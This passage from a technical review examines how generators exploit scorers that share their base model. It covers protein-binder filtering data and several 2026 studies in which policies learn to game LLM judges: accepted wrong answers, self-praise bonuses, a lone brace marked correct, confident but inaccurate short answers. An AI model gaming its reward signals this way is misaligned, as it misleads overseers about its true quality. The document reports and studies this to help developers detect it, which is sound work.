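ProtDBench also includes 571 RFdiffusion designs that had passed an AlphaFold 2 filter before a laboratory tested them. Of these, 139 (24%) bound. Liu and colleagues then applied two verifiers to the designs. AF2-IG, the AlphaFold 2 version used in the original filter, starts from the designed structure as an initial guess, so its prediction is not independent of the design. The other verifier, Protenix-Mini, is a smaller version of Protenix.

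| Target | Tested designs that bound | Success rate among designs AF2-IG accepted | Success rate among designs Protenix-Mini accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mdm2 | 55 of 96 (57%) | 59% | 62% |
| IL-7Rα | 32 of 95 (34%) | 32% | 41% |
| Insulin receptor | 18 of 95 (19%) | 17% | 30% |
| Influenza haemagglutinin | 16 of 95 (17%) | 12% | No binders accepted |
| PD-L1 | 12 of 95 (13%) | 13% | 39% |
| TrkA | 6 of 95 (6%) | 7% | No binders accepted |
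| All | 139 of 571 (24%) | 25% | 48% |

Applying AF2-IG again rejected more than a quarter of the designs, but these had bound nearly as often as the ones it kept. Han's analysis of repeated checks predicts this, because the first filter had already removed the failures that AlphaFold 2 could detect.

Much of the apparent doubling of the success rate with Protenix-Mini comes from the mix of targets. Nearly half of the designs it accepted were for Mdm2, the easiest target. Choosing designs at random in the same mix would have given a success rate of about 38%, so better selection within each target accounts for only about 10 of the 24 points gained. Protenix-Mini was also much stricter, keeping 58 of the binders compared with 104 for AF2-IG, and a stricter AF2-IG threshold might have closed some of the gap. The numbers for single targets are small. Even so, a different predictor found useful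 differences among designs that the original one could no longer distinguish.

AlphaFold 2 evaluated these designs only after RFdiffusion had made them, so the table measures repeated selection rather than a closed loop. BindCraft comes closer to a loop because AlphaFold 2 both guides and filters its designs. Its developers reported in 2025 that between 10% and 100% of their tested designs bound, depending on the target. A generator can therefore share its scorer's assumptions and still produce proteins that work. To measure how much this sharing inflates the scores, a laboratory would have to test BindCraft's designs alongside designs with equal AlphaFold scores from a method that never used AlphaFold.

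## How to test a training pipeline for shared errors

To find out whether sharing a base model harms training, a developer has to compare generators and scorers that share one with pairs that don't. The most informative design uses two base model families. The developer builds a generator and a scorer from each, trains both scorers on the same preference data, and runs all four pairings with the same prompts and settings. The developer then evaluates each trained generator against ground truth.

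### Four pairings

Suppose the trained generators reach the following accuracies (the numbers are invented).

| | Scorer A | Scorer B |
|---|---|---|
| Generator A | 62% | 68% |
| Generator B | 66% | 60% |

The sharing effect is the average of the related pairs minus the average of the unrelated pairs:

(62 + 60 − 68 − 66) / 2 = −6 points

Each generator and each scorer appears in one related and one unrelated pair, so differences in their general strength cancel in the average. If scorer B were better and raised both of its results by 5 points, generator A's results alone would give an estimate of −11 and generator B's an estimate of −1, but the average would still be −6.

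A sharing effect of −6 does not by itself show that training amplified an error. If both generators had started at 50%, all four pairs would have improved, but the related pairs would have improved less. The developer therefore also needs to calculate the effect separately on the questions that each generator tended to get wrong before training, because the overall average can hide damage there, as in the filtering example.

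The test also needs many questions. With 200 questions per pairing, the 95% margin of error on the sharing effect is about 7 points, so an effect of −6 points could be chance. With 2,000 questions, the margin is about 2 points. Results also vary with the random seed used in training, so each pairing needs several training runs with different seeds.

### Experiments that run part of the design

Nobody appears to have published an experiment with this design that uses ground truth as the outcome. The crossed experiment with Qwen and Llama reward models trained all four pairings, but it measured quality with other reward models, and its estimate was imprecise.

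In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) used all four pairings to measure a different outcome, the spread of a hidden preference. They trained Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 1.7B as generators, each with a judge built on the same model and with one built on the other. They used a prompt or fine-tuning to give the judge a favourite animal. The generator wrote lists of invented words or numbers that could not contain the animals' names, and its reward was the judge's log-probability for each list. A matching run used a judge with a different favourite. After 80 steps of GRPO, they measured how far apart the two generators' own preferences had moved.

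Judges built on the generator's own model passed on their preference in 18 of 46 versions of the experiment, and judges built on the other model did so in none. On average, the relative likelihood of the two animals' names differed between twins by about 3% with own-model judges and 0.4% with other-model judges. The difference between the two kinds of judge was clear when Kim and Choi gave more weight to the more precise results, and borderline when they weighted all versions equally.

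The other-model judges had the same favourite animals, but these preferences led them to favour different lists. Kim and Choi also tried two 8-billion-parameter judges, one from each family, and neither passed on its preference in any of eight versions where the generator's own model had, so belonging to the same family was not enough either. The result therefore concerns judges that start from the generator's exact weights. The effects were tiny, rarely changed which animal the generator named, and involved a harmless preference rather than an error.

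Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, checked results against known answers but used only one family of generators. Two small Qwen2.5 models trained on GSM8K problems, with rewards from Qwen, Llama or OLMo judges that saw each solution but not the correct answer. Average accuracy on new problems rose by no more than 4 points in any of the 12 pairings, although the judges accepted more and more answers. When rewards were based on the correct answers instead, the smaller generator still gained little, but the larger one gained 5.4 points, so the judges' rewards were the problem for the larger model.

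The table shows the smaller generator, which started at 33% accuracy, with the three largest judges. Wang set each judge's threshold so that it accepted 80% of correct answers before training.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted in steps 101–150 | Generator's accuracy at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 16% | 47% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28% | 76% | 30% |
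| OLMo 2 7B | 27% | 89% | 21% |

The related judge resisted best, but it was also the most accurate initially. Training Llama and OLMo generators against the same judges would show whether its advantage came from accuracy or from being related. In a comparison between judges closer in accuracy, the unrelated judge did better. Qwen2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 3B were about equally good at telling the smaller generator's right answers from its wrong ones, but the Qwen judge ended up accepting 99% of the wrong answers and the Llama judge 91%. These two judges differ in size, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of family either.

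Singh, Sredharan and colleagues (2026), in *RL with Learnable Textual Feedback*, paired small Qwen and Llama models in all four combinations. Accuracy on MATH-500 ranged from 44.6% to 48.7%, and the effect of sharing a model family was about −0.7 points. This experiment measures how sharing affects advice rather than scoring, because the second model in each pair only wrote advice and the reward came from the known answer.

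### A second scorer of different ancestry

Another check needs only one training run. During training, a scorer from a different model family rates the same outputs as the training scorer, and the developer checks whether the two sets of scores diverge. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) does this every 20 steps. A fixed bias in either scorer shifts all of its scores equally, so it cannot cause the divergence. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) applies a second scorer only to the final version of a Qwen model trained against a Qwen scorer. That can reveal disagreement about the finished model but not whether training caused it.

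Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a Qwen model to answer medical and scientific questions. A training verifier checked each answer against a list of criteria, and a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked it again. The team took the criteria that the training verifier had newly marked as met since the last checkpoint and measured the share that all three panel members rejected. With GPT-4o mini as the training verifier, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions. With the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

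The panel used the same criteria as the verifier, so it could not detect what the criteria left out. Even when the model was trained with the stronger verifier, judges given the criteria preferred it to the original, while judges without them preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and less concise. Using a second scorer derived from a different model does not fix a gap in the instructions that both scorers follow.

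A second scorer also misses the errors it shares with the first, and shared errors are common even across model families. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), Gemma 3 12B trained on its own verdicts about GSM8K answers. In three of five runs, it accepted more of its own answers, although they were correct no more often. In two of those runs, the rate at which a Qwen judge accepted wrong answers also rose, from 35% to 62% in one and 64% in the other. The rise in both judges' scores would have looked like progress to a developer without the correct answers.

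The same Qwen judge accepted only about 1% of those wrong answers when it had to solve each problem before seeing the proposed solution. This is an easy improvement where the judge can solve the problem. It should help less with a shared misconception, because the judge's own solution may contain the same mistake.

The training judge's ability may also affect how well a second scorer catches errors. Wang had a Llama judge check wrong answers that had fooled Qwen judges. Answers learned against the smallest Qwen judge were hardly more likely than usual to fool the Llama judge, but some of those learned against larger Qwen judges fooled it too.

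### Labelled samples from each pair

A developer can measure a scorer's errors directly with a small set of answers that have ground-truth labels. Each generator needs a separate sample, because a scorer's error rate depends on which generator produced the answers. Wang tested four judges on both Qwen generators before training. With thresholds set to accept 80% of right answers from each generator, every judge accepted a higher share of the larger generator's wrong answers. The Llama 3B judge accepted 45% of wrong answers from the smaller generator and 54% from the larger one.

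This pairwise calibration can still miss a blind spot that overall error rates don't reveal, as in the filtering example. Sorting the labelled answers by topic could reveal it, but the developer has to guess which topics to separate. A sample of 200 answers from that example would also contain only about 10 wrong answers to blind questions.

Calibration also goes out of date. Wang had adjusted every judge's scores using labelled answers from the untrained generators, but the false acceptance rate rose from 16% to 47% with the best judge in the table. The developer therefore needs new labels as the generator changes.

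### The generator's own errors

Developers often test verifiers on artificial errors, such as blank answers or strings known to fool language models. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, show why this can give the wrong warning. Some judges mark a lone opening brace as a correct answer to a mathematics problem, but a generator that never writes one cannot learn to exploit the fault. They define an error's exposure as

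exposure = how often the generator makes the error × how often the judge accepts it

The number of rewards a shared error earns depends on how often the policy makes it and how often the judge passes it. Suppose a policy gives 256 answers per training step. An error that occurs in 2% of answers and passes 60% of the time earns about three rewards per step. One that occurs in 0.5% of answers and passes 90% of the time earns about one, although it would look more dangerous in a test of the judge alone.

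The team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model against seven judges. The model almost never made the 14 artificial errors on its own (19 times in 174,760 responses), so the team added them to its fine-tuning data at different rates. In all 12 runs where the model exploited an error, the first one it exploited had the highest exposure. The judge's acceptance rate alone predicted the first exploited error in only 6 of those runs, and the model's error rate alone in 2.

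All the exploitation occurred on hard problems, where a false acceptance is often the only reward in its group, so a sample of easy questions would miss it. Initial exposure predicts only which error spreads first. In several runs, that error was later replaced by one the judge accepted more often. The planted errors were meaningless strings and empty claims, so it is still untested whether exposure predicts the spread of a plausible false belief equally well.

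### A test bed with a planted bias

Researchers can also plant a known bias in a judge and see whether the policy learns to exploit it. Wang, Hao and colleagues built a test bed for this, called CHERRL, in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). A clean judge scores each answer against written criteria, and a second judge adds a bonus of 0.5 if the answer has a chosen feature. The policy trains on the total, while the researchers also track the clean score.

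Qwen3-4B was trained with four biases on each of two datasets, VerInstruct (instruction-following) and HealthBench (medical questions). Hacking began when the gap between the two scores had grown and the feature had become common in high-scoring answers. The table gives the step at which hacking began.

| Feature that earned the bonus | VerInstruct | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Particular words | 116 | 91 |
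| Phrases of blessing | No hacking | 68 |
| Praise for its own answer | 478 | 460 |
| A particular format | 301 | No hacking |

The policy learned to exploit a bias sooner when the rewarded feature was already more common in successful answers. During the first 60 steps, the odds of self-praise on VerInstruct were about half as high in successful answers as in unsuccessful ones, and hacking took 478 steps to appear. The rewarded words were slightly more common in successful answers, and hacking appeared after 116 steps. Wang and colleagues suspect that hacking didn't appear in the other two settings because the policy rarely produced the feature there. It might still have appeared with longer training.

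A benchmark scored by a language model can also hide damage. In the VerInstruct runs, adding the self-praise bias lowered the final score on IFBench, a test of instruction-following, from 33.3 to 23.7. The score on Arena-Hard, which uses a language-model judge, rose from 8.5 to 10.5.

CHERRL can measure how quickly a known bias takes hold, but it can't detect errors that the policy shares with the clean judge. The policy and both judges were Qwen models, so any error they all accept would also raise the clean judge's score. Replacing the clean judge with known answers would let CHERRL test for shared errors.

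### Hiding who wrote an answer

If a judge favours answers it recognises as its own, disguising them might reduce this bias. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2025) had five language models answer questions about long passages and compare their own answers with other models'. They focused on cases where the judge's answer was wrong and the other was right. When two words in the judge's answer were replaced with synonyms, the judge recognised it less often and chose the right answer more often. The same changes had much less effect on judges comparing two other models' answers, so a loss of quality does not explain the result.

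Mahbub and Feng then tried to remove the difference in style completely by having the judge paraphrase the competing answer in its own words, but self-preference rose again. Unable to use style, the judge apparently chose the answer it agreed with. Part of this effect may be a general failure to recognise wrong answers, which Roytburg and colleagues found in much of the earlier evidence for self-preference. Disguising authorship can therefore reduce favouritism towards familiar writing, but it does not correct a false belief that the judge and generator share.

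### Correcting one known bias

A developer who finds a bias can subtract it from the score, but training may then exploit another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against a reward model also built on Llama, with a penalty for every token to discourage long answers. The answers became shorter, but they also became more confident and less accurate on TriviaQA, a test of open-ended factual questions. Accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU did not change. Without the penalty, confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed at their starting levels, so the penalty caused both changes.

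Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of responses can reliably distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the bias elsewhere or lowers true quality. This holds even if the developer knows the true quality of every response in the set, because training can lead the policy to produce responses outside that set. The same problem arises when a developer mixes several scorers or refits the scorer during training.

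Developers should test a corrected scorer with at least two policies, either by training them against it or by using it for best-of-n selection. They should then measure the outputs' correctness and track features the correction did not target, such as confidence and flattery. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published methods for correcting biases in preference learning and found that none reported enough evidence to show that the bias had been removed rather than moved elsewhere.
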